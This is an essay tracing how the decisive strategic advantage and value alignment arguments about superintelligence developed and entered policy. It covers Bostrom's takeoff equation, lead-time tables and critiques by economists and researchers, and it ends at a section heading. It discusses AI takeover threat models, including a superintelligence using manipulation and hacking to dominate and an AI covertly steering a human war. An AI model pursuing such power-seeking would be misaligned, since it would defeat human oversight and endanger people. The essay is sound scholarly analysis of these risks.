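# Strategic Advantage and Value Alignment: How Two Arguments About Superintelligence Entered AI Policy in the 2010s

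## Background: the two arguments, their authors and the AI of the time

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence far more capable than any human being. During the 2010s, a fairly small group of philosophers and computer scientists persuaded a much larger public, and eventually several governments, to ask whether building one could end in catastrophe. They relied mostly on two arguments. One, usually called decisive strategic advantage, is that the first project to build such a system might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The other, usually called value alignment, is that nobody knows how to give a machine goals that match human values.

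Both arguments predate the 2010s. In July 2014 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom presented them together for general readers in *Superintelligence*. He compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, but added that humans would have one advantage gorillas lacked, because humans get to make the first move.

### The terms

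Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which tries to refute Bostrom's book, Sebastian Benthall (2017) called this definition "provocative but fuzzy" and complained that Bostrom offers no way to measure such intelligence. General AI, or AGI, need only match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else meets neither definition.

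Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called it slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. In Bostrom's growth model, whether one happens depends on how much effort goes into improving AI and how hard it is to improve.

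A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already named the kind of world order that might follow. In a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a world government or a machine.

Value alignment means making an AI system's objectives match human values. According to *AI alignment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the phrase "value alignment problem"; he popularised it from 2014. Bostrom preferred "control problem" for the task of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Some people in the field disliked that name because it suggested struggling to correct an AI that already had the wrong goals.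 They wanted a term for giving it the right goals from the start.

Their quarrel over a label was about framing, the way a problem is stated, which affects what causes, victims and remedies people consider. If the problem is framed as a decisive strategic advantage, the cause is the gap between the leader and everyone else, which suggests political remedies such as agreements between rivals or limits on a race. If it is framed as value alignment, the cause is a mistake in specifying goals, and the remedy is research by the people who build the systems. An accurate framing can still leave a good deal out. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) objected that writers on the subject had treated the risk as technical when it was political. In his thought experiment, programmers have solved the technical side of alignment, but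 harm still comes from automated firms that the market selects only for growth.

In the case for catastrophe, misaligned goals cause the harm and the strategic advantage makes it irreversible. In Benthall's reconstruction, a research project builds a machine that can improve itself, and the machine does so to pursue whatever goal its programmers gave it. Improvement is easy enough that each improvement leads to more, so the machine gains a decisive strategic advantage and determines what happens to everybody else. Because its goals probably differ from human ones, the result is a disaster that nobody can undo. People might still suffer badly from a misaligned system without the advantage, but they could hope to switch it off and build a better one, while a dominant system that was not misaligned might be a blessing. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review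 of Bostrom's book, noted this dependence when he wrote that a single project could achieve its goals on a global scale, "whatever those goals might be".

### Precursors and organisations

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made the alignment argument in 1960, though not under that name. He wrote in *Science* that if people give a task to a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good argued that there could be an intelligence explosion. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts his reasoning that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines. He concluded that it would be the last invention people ever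 need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, took up Good's idea under the name "singularity" and listed human extinction among the possible consequences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, considered an AI's power and its goals together at the start of the 2000s. He used "Friendly AI" for a benevolent system whose actions, on the whole, benefit humanity. In what he called his default scenario, the first machine to improve itself beyond the human level would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world, and the open question was what a Friendly AI would choose to do with it. The 2014 case had the same core more than a decade later. Burden counts most thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative and sees a change of method after it, as Yudkowsky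 and Bostrom began to reason about AI systems using decision theory.

Four organisations developed the arguments. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California in 2000. It first aimed to build a Friendly AI, later turned to work on safety, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in May 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

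In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees had placed Vinge and other believers in a singularity at or beyond "the visionary fringe", yet nine years later he helped found a centre whose main topic was the dangers of AI. The four bodies were linked by shared money as well as by Tallinn's double role. Brundage notes that when the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015, $1.5 million of it was to go toward a centre that Bostrom led.

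### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The profession first responded formally well before Bostrom's book. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the researchers' society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI named Good and Vinge in its description of the study and asked the panel to respond to concerns about loss of human control. The society listed twenty-five members, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, but nobody from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's.

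The panel divided into three groups. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes them as covering near-term concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. After months of email and telephone calls, members met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

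In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The long-term group wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention to shorter-term challenges. The panel also discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, systems that can explain their reasoning, and liability when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen. Members still agreed that research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

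The interim report is good evidence of what prominent researchers believed in 2009, but weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and did not explain the scepticism, beyond remarking that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Some members of the study also thought the event still needed defining, which makes it awkward to reassure the public about it. The doubts may not have extended to human-level AI. Pueyo, relying on another AAAI document from the same study, thinks the participants took its eventual arrival for granted.

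The chairs and six other members presented the work in July 2009 at IJCAI, the field's international joint conference. Horvitz later said that the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a standing project at Stanford, grew out of it. But the mood the panel recorded did not last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from five years later, Selman recalled that his colleagues had seen no great urgency in 2009 and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Since then, he said, "a good fraction" of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

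### What AI could and could not do, 2012–2018

Machine perception started to work because of deep learning. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and a deep one stacks those units in many layers. The core ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the data and computing power they needed by several orders of magnitude. In autumn 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against the runner-up's 26 per cent. By 2015 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had trained networks to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and they reached human level in most of the games tested. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at Go, a board game with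 far too many possible positions for exhaustive search.

The computation used for leading AI systems had typically doubled about every two years since 1960, but in the 2010s it grew far faster. Burden gives a doubling time of 3.4 months after 2012. A later analysis that he reproduces gives 5.7 months until about 2015 and 9.9 months afterwards.

These systems were still narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, and AlphaGo played only Go. AI was especially weak at language. Selman's slides include a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. People understand that "it" means the table without noticing the ambiguity. Selman listed this kind of common sense, along with the deeper meaning of language, among the important unknowns. OpenAI did not release GPT-3, the language model that Burden uses to illustrate the move toward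 general-purpose systems, until 2020. So the people who argued about superintelligence between 2012 and 2018 had never used a machine that could converse on almost any subject or write a working program on request.

Researchers could reasonably read the available evidence in different ways. Critics pointed to the narrowness of existing programs, but Brundage thought that many of them had missed Bostrom's claim. Bostrom allowed that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but argued that making them safe might be hard enough to justify starting the research now. The limits of the programs of 2015 don't refute that argument, though they do bear on how urgent the work was. Selman admitted that the field had not foreseen the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. That is a reason to give the confident scepticism of 2009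 less weight, but it doesn't show that the alarming forecasts were better.

### Chronology, 2008–2019

- 2008: Horvitz convenes the AAAI panel. Stephen Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives", on the intermediate goals that a goal-seeking AI would tend to acquire.
- February 2009: The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar. Its chairs publish their interim report in August.
- Autumn 2012: A deep neural network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.
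- April 2014: Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warn in the *Huffington Post* against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.
- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute releases an open letter on robust and beneficial AI, and Musk announces his $10 million gift.
- March 2016: AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol by four games to one.
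- October 2016: The White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each publish a report on AI.
- January 2017: The Future of Life Institute holds a conference at Asilomar, which produces the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.
- April 2018: A House of Lords select committee reports on AI in the United Kingdom.
- April 2019: The European Commission's expert group on AI publishes its ethics guidelines.

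## How a technical lead was supposed to become a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took three chapters to get from a machine of human ability to one that could rule the world. Chapter 4 is about how fast such a machine would go on improving, chapter 5 about how far one project could pull ahead of the others, and chapter 6 about what the leader could do with its abilities. He did not number his steps, but they run in this order:

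1. A machine matches the general reasoning of an ordinary adult who has the tools and information of 2014.
2. From that level the machine is fairly easy to improve, because its makers can run it on more computers and give it more to read.
3. More and more effort goes into improving it. People work harder on a project that looks promising, and later the machine does most of the design work itself.
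4. The takeoff is therefore likely to last somewhere between minutes and a few years, and unlikely to last decades.
5. Rivals in important technologies have usually been months or years apart, so when the leader becomes superintelligent nobody else is close.
6. Superintelligence brings enough power to overcome everybody else.
7. A machine with that much power has fewer reasons than a human government to leave its rivals alone, so it forms a singleton.

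Bostrom hedged several of these steps. He granted that nothing like step 4 had ever happened. In chapter 4, he also called a slow takeoff improbable but said he could not exclude one.

### The growth equation

Step 4 depends on a short equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists it. Bostrom admitted that the equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms. It is still useful for working out what a fast takeoff would require.

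Bostrom divided the effort that goes into improving an AI system into three parts: the system's own, that of the project running it, and that of the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which it contributes more than the other two combined.

Suppose that recalcitrance stays constant at k, and that the system, working alone, devotes all its intelligence, I, to improving itself. Then

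dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = Ae^(t/k)

where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling every 0.69k units of time. It need not be alarming. A savings account at 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially, as Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out in a series of posts on the singularity, and nobody wakes up to find that theirs has exploded. So Bostrom needed a short doubling time as well as a feedback loop. He thought that it might be a matter of seconds in some scenarios, because software can change at electronic speed while factories cannot.

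His other example is more dramatic. He began with a system that doubles in capability every 18 months while outside researchers apply a constant effort, c. That is roughly the historical pace of Moore's law, the regular fall in the price of computing power, combined with better software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if the work keeps getting easier, so he set recalcitrance at 1/I, which makes the growth rate cI. Then he let the system join in. Total effort becomes c + I, and

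dI/dt = (c + I)I

At the crossover I equals c, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the ones after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before month 18, when the formula makes it infinite. No physical system can do that, and Bostrom expected the curve to flatten as the system neared the limits of what matter can compute.

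Other assumptions give much less dramatic growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the system improves at a steady rate. If recalcitrance rises more slowly, progress speeds up but never becomes exponential. Bostrom claimed only that feedback tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been. That is correct, but how much faster depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes as capability grows.

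Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low near the human level because of what he called overhangs, existing resources that a new machine could use at once. One was hardware. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times the computing power. Another was content. He imagined a system that understood what it read only as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed and finished the Library of Congress in a few weeks. He thought an overhang of ready-made algorithms was less likely, though discovering a single missing insight might have the same effect if it took a system from well below human level to far above it in one step.

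One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, found the argument from overhangs weak, objecting that both overhangs are one-off events that people had probably used up already. Later history mostly supports this objection for the content overhang. Bostrom's point depended on the machine not having read the material already, but developers trained the language models of the 2020s on a large part of the public internet well before those models reasoned as generally as an adult. The hardware overhang has held up better. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has just finished training one already owns enough machines to run many copies.

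A more basic complaint concerned I, the variable for intelligence in the growth equation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which an online critic posted in December 2018, distinguished three things that Bostrom calls intelligence: the whole range of human mental abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The equation requires the second meaning, because only a quantity can be differentiated. But the argument that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI relies on the first, since designing AI is one of the many things people can do. According to the critic, Bostrom could support either a quick takeoff or a machine that was good at everything, but not both with the same definition.

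A commenter replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once. If each ability helps to improve the others, the whole set can grow exponentially, just as a single number can. But this doesn't show that the growth would be fast, because if progress needs all the abilities in some fixed balance, the one that is hardest to improve holds back the rest. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had raised similar concerns a few weeks earlier in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He thought that the classic arguments relied on loose concepts and simplified thought experiments, and that few people had scrutinised them in detail.

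### What a six-month lead is worth

If steps 1 to 4 hold and two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25 | about 1.2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
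| 1 week | 26 | about 67 million |

Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute three years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argued that a state that set off an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might end up many technological generations ahead of them. He thought a lead of that size was much more likely to let the state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than any single new generation of weapons would be.

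When progress accelerates, a fixed lead in time also produces a growing gap in capability. In Bostrom's 18-month example, a follower six months behind trails by a factor of only 1.26 when the leader reaches the crossover. Once the leader has improved a thousandfold from that point, the factor is about 260.

Bostrom used this to argue that even a takeoff of moderate speed could produce a single winner. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach what he called strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Although the two takeoffs would overlap, a project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover, while the rival was still relying mostly on human engineers.

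To judge whether a six-month lead is realistic, Bostrom looked at the history of six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
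| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

He noted that gaps had been far longer in earlier times, when China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years. The twentieth-century gaps were all longer than a fast takeoff, which would last hours or days, and much shorter than a slow one. He concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would in a slow takeoff, and that either outcome was possible in a moderate one.

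Six cases are not many, and Bostrom admitted that they resemble AI only loosely. He thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison, since they need no new factories, and mentioned that British government cryptographers had known the main ideas of public-key encryption for some years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. The arms-race cases also undermine step 6 a little, because in none of the six did the country that came first go on to dominate the world, even with a lead of four or five years.

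### What the ratio leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but in practice followers copy. Bostrom acknowledged that the laggards in his table had often benefited from espionage and published information, and that seeing an invention work encourages others to build it. He replied that a follower who is too primitive may be unable to use what the leader has found, just as a cyclist who drops too far behind another rider loses shelter from the wind. An AI system might also leak less than a company, because its parts would not be disgruntled employees whom a competitor could poach or bribe.

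He thought a rival might need months to switch to a better approach, even if it could closely observe the leader's work. In the reading group session on this chapter, run by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant did not see why, since a government that had the leader's code could simply run it. Another participant answered years later that the code might suit only the leader's computers, or that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. Any such delay would be enough to protect the lead if the takeoff lasted a few days, but probably not if it lasted a few years.

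Grace noticed a different problem in Bostrom's account of the period before the crossover. If most of the improvement in the leader's system during that period comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world must be improving at a similar rate. The leader therefore has little chance to pull away until its system takes over the work of improving itself.

The need for hardware could also slow a leader down. Competing projects buy chips from the same manufacturers and may rent machines from the same cloud companies. If a leader wants a thousand times more computing power, its suppliers can raise their prices or refuse, and Bostrom himself estimated that building new chip factories normally takes years. A project could conceivably double its capability every week while improvements come from software alone, but not if it needs new buildings.

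Even a project 64 times as capable as its nearest rival may be small compared with everybody else put together. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's post that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world. That would make it equivalent to ten trillion dollars of spending, when world output was around eighty trillion.

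A 10,000-fold advantage takes a little over thirteen doublings, so a six-month lead produces one only if capability doubles about every two weeks. A project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold gain, so doubling every four weeks is enough. The argument is therefore easier to make for larger projects, because the takeoff can be slower. But no government could fail to notice a hundred-billion-dollar project, and Bostrom expected states to nationalise any effort on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff.

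Christiano's critics said that his standard for a decisive strategic advantage was too high, because a project could gain one by stealing most of the world's output or defeating the major armies, without producing most of that output itself. He replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its property confiscated than to confiscate other people's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he did not think such a change was likely. Without one, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

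### From capability to control

Step 6 has the least argument behind it. At the start of chapter 6, Bostrom observed that people dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than other animals' brains, which let them accumulate technology over generations. Something much cleverer than people could do the same much faster. He then listed six "superpowers" that would give it an advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money.

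The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom cared about intelligence only as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, so any kind of intelligence that did not provide this ability was not a concern.

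The reply is fair, but it makes step 6 nearly true by definition, so the argument now depends entirely on step 4. A system that improves its own code has shown that it can improve code, but to reach a decisive advantage it must also get better at persuading officials, running factories and winning wars, where practice is slow and experiments can't be rushed. Bostrom's picture is most plausible for hacking and software research, where feedback is quick.

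Participants in the reading group also argued over whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men, were a precedent. Sceptics pointed to European diseases, the seizure of rulers and the Spaniards' many local allies. Some years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he thought the allies strengthened the comparison, because an AI system could take over in the same way, by advising one side in a world war that looked to everyone like a conflict between human factions.

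The conquest of the Americas does answer the objection that a machine has no army, but it isn't a good guide to a lead of months, because the two hemispheres had developed separately for thousands of years. According to Bostrom, wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but did not reach the Americas until after Columbus. The comparison works only if AI produces a comparable amount of progress within those months.

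### Why the leader would form a singleton

A power that can dominate the world may decide not to. Bostrom's example was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and might have kept its monopoly by force. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, among others, advocated a first strike or the threat of one. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and an international agency would have controlled uranium, thorium and nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan, expecting the other members to outvote the Soviet Union.

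Bostrom then asked what holds human groups back, and whether the same things would restrain a machine.

- Most people and states value each extra unit of wealth or territory less than the one before. Few would stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine's goals might have no such diminishing returns.
- People follow rules and social roles, or stop at good enough. An artificial agent might simply maximise.
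- Revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised, which makes people cautious. A superintelligence could be surer of the result.
- Conspirators cannot trust one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can then push out the other twenty-five, and so on down. A single unified system does not have this problem.
- Conquest by nuclear war would have been hideously expensive in lives and money. With a big enough technological lead, a country might disarm the others without killing anyone.

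Several of these points depend on what kind of machine people build. The claims about goals without limit belong to the argument about alignment, and the point about conspirators assumes that the winner is a single agent rather than a company, a ministry or thousands of copies with different instructions. If the system's owners control it and quarrel, steps 1 to 6 might be right and step 7 still fail.

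A singleton would not have to be a tyranny, and could even be a set of global norms with the means to enforce them. Bostrom said that a benevolent power might reasonably use a temporary lead to end arms races. He saw no clear moral objection if the leader won people over by persuasion and set up a fair world government. However, the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan suggests that people would not be very willing to trust a leader who promised this.

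### Slow takeoffs and many systems

Christiano returned to the subject in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which gave a testable definition of a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is extremely fast by ordinary standards, since the world economy takes more than twenty years to double at recent growth rates. But in a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy before anybody has a superintelligence. By the time somebody did, many firms and governments would own systems nearly as good as the best one, and nobody would be taken by surprise. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because, before someone builds an incredibly powerful system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one and put it to work. The economist Robin Hanson had reached a similar view from the history of economic growth.

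K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, questioned whether there had to be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described how AI could reach and pass human ability as a large collection of separate services, each doing a bounded task such as designing a chip or translating a document. Some services would help develop others, so AI research could still speed up enormously. The self-improvement would take place across an industry, and no single agent would have to contain it or benefit from it.

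Drexler's picture separates how capable AI becomes from who holds the capability. Grace had already drawn that distinction in her notes on the chapter. She wrote that all the running copies of an AI program might be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts combined, and the program might still have no strategic advantage, because different people control different copies. She added that this usually happens with new technology, and that the inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world.

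Drexler's services are less reassuring if customers want agents that can pursue a broad goal without constant instructions, and pay more for them. Even then, there could be many agents with many owners. The objection is strong against steps 5 and 7, but it is a much weaker argument that any individual agent would be safe.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala lowered the requirement from a decisive strategic advantage to a "major strategic advantage", a lead big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not big enough for world domination. A system that could cause a pandemic or shut down essential infrastructure would have one, even if governments could eventually defeat it. With this definition, the argument doesn't require an AI that beats everybody, and it can hold even in a slow takeoff with several competitors. But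 it no longer implies a permanent outcome, because the survivors may recover.

Kokotajlo defended the stronger claim in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that the leader's advantage depends on how much progress fits into its head start. If the whole world is progressing many times faster than today, a lead of a year or less might contain as much progress as decades of ordinary history. An army with weapons decades ahead of its enemy's would win easily.

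A slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, makes a single winner less likely but does not rule one out. As in the lag table, the value of a lead depends on the growth rate. When the economy doubles in four years, a six-month lead equals about three years of growth at recent rates. When it doubles in one year, the same lead equals a little over a decade. American leads of three to five years in nuclear weapons and missiles did not prove decisive, but a decade might, if the leader kept its secrets and used the lead before its rivals caught up. AI capability could also double much faster than economic output, which would make a six-month lead larger still.

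### Catastrophe without a winner

Some later writers described catastrophes in which no one gains a decisive advantage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasted decisive catastrophes, which are sudden, such as an AI takeover, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken political and economic systems until a further shock brings them down. Her "Perfect Storm" scenario, as Jedlička (2026) recounts it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights, any of which might be survivable alone.

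*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of human influence, in which AI systems replace people as workers and economic decision-makers, produce more and more of the culture, and take over the work of the state, so that institutions gradually stop serving human interests. Competition and convenience are enough to cause this, even if no AI system plans it or gets ahead of the others.

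These accounts avoid every difficulty about six-month leads. But because they involve no dominant power that could make the harm permanent, they need an explanation of why people would not notice that things were going wrong and stop it.

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group mainly for describing feedback that makes the risks worse and leaving out feedback that would check them. People interpret a new technology, organise for or against it, and change its course. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expected the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which would make a uniform worldwide slide less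 likely.

He then proposed the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of superintelligence rather than its arrival. If enough people believe a threshold is near, they may act strongly enough to delay or prevent it, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. Expectations could affect a decisive strategic advantage in the same way, since states that think one is possible have strong reasons to race for it, steal it or stop it.

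Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance works. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička grants that their direct effect was often short-lived. Nineteenth-century employers and governments also still needed workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens when that need disappears, and they assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička is right that they treat the possibility of conflict too briefly, but he doesn't estimate how likely a successful revolt would be. He also allows that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and by then people might have little bargaining power left.

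## Economists' objections to a sudden takeoff

Bostrom's argument depends on AI improving very fast and on one project keeping most of the improvement for itself. Both are claims about growth, which economists study, and between 2008 and 2018 a handful of them examined the argument in detail. Most doubted it, for different reasons.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts about what they called "foom", an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. MIRI collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

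Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to improve computers. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

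After reading *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI. His argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is ability at a great many mental tasks, and most of those tasks draw on many separate skills.
2. A system that beats people at nearly everything therefore needs thousands of improvements, few of which make much difference alone.
3. People all over the world are looking for such improvements, and they usually sell what they find.
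4. A project that shares its discoveries helps its rivals, while one that hides them gives up income it could have used to grow.

If all four are true, a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources is very unlikely to improve faster than everyone else combined. Hanson imagined somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron. That person might picture industry as an object that one blacksmith could forge and wave about in the town square.

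In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson pointed out that world output had doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years once industry took hold, a sixtyfold acceleration. Another acceleration of that size would cut the doubling time to three months. He thought the world economy could speed up like that, but not one small team inside it.

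Yudkowsky accepted most of Hanson's account of what lets one competitor pull far ahead, including a design that depends on a few crucial choices and rivals who learn little from one another. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had not, since a mouse makes a programmer only a little quicker while a better brain is better at everything the brain does.

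Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts from the debate, he suggested that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors, so that getting better at modelling other minds helped them model their own. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still share about 95 per cent of their genetic material. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson instead thinks that several modest changes to the brain made language and cultural evolution possible. On this view, humans came to dominate because whole communities accumulated knowledge, which is closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than to Yudkowsky's.

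### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the dispute in terms economists could use. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind works on improving itself, through more computing power or better algorithms, and becomes able to do more of that work. The process accelerates if each round of improvement makes a bigger one possible, and dies out if each round leads to a smaller one.

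He had conceded in the debate that most self-improving programs would stall. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can optimise its own code. It then runs faster, but it is no better at optimising, so a second pass gains almost nothing. To avoid stalling, an AI would have to keep getting better at improving itself.

Yudkowsky drew on evidence from hominid evolution and chess programs, among other things. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, yet hominid brains kept growing. He inferred that the returns on extra brain tissue must have been rising, presumably because evolution had found better ways to wire it. He warned against using brain size as a direct measure of how intelligence scales. As a next step, he proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which historical observations would refute it.

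This approach was fair, but he didn't have a measured curve for AI research, and a trend over millions of years of natural selection can't be used to predict whether a software project would take a week or a century. High returns also don't rebut Hanson's third premise. If better AI makes research more productive everywhere, the rest of the world speeds up as well.

Language models have since weakened part of Hanson's case, because developers used broadly the same training method to make them good at translation, programming and law, without building thousands of separate skills by hand. But several companies now sell models of similar ability and have freely copied one another's methods, which strengthens another part of his case.

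### Nordhaus's six tests

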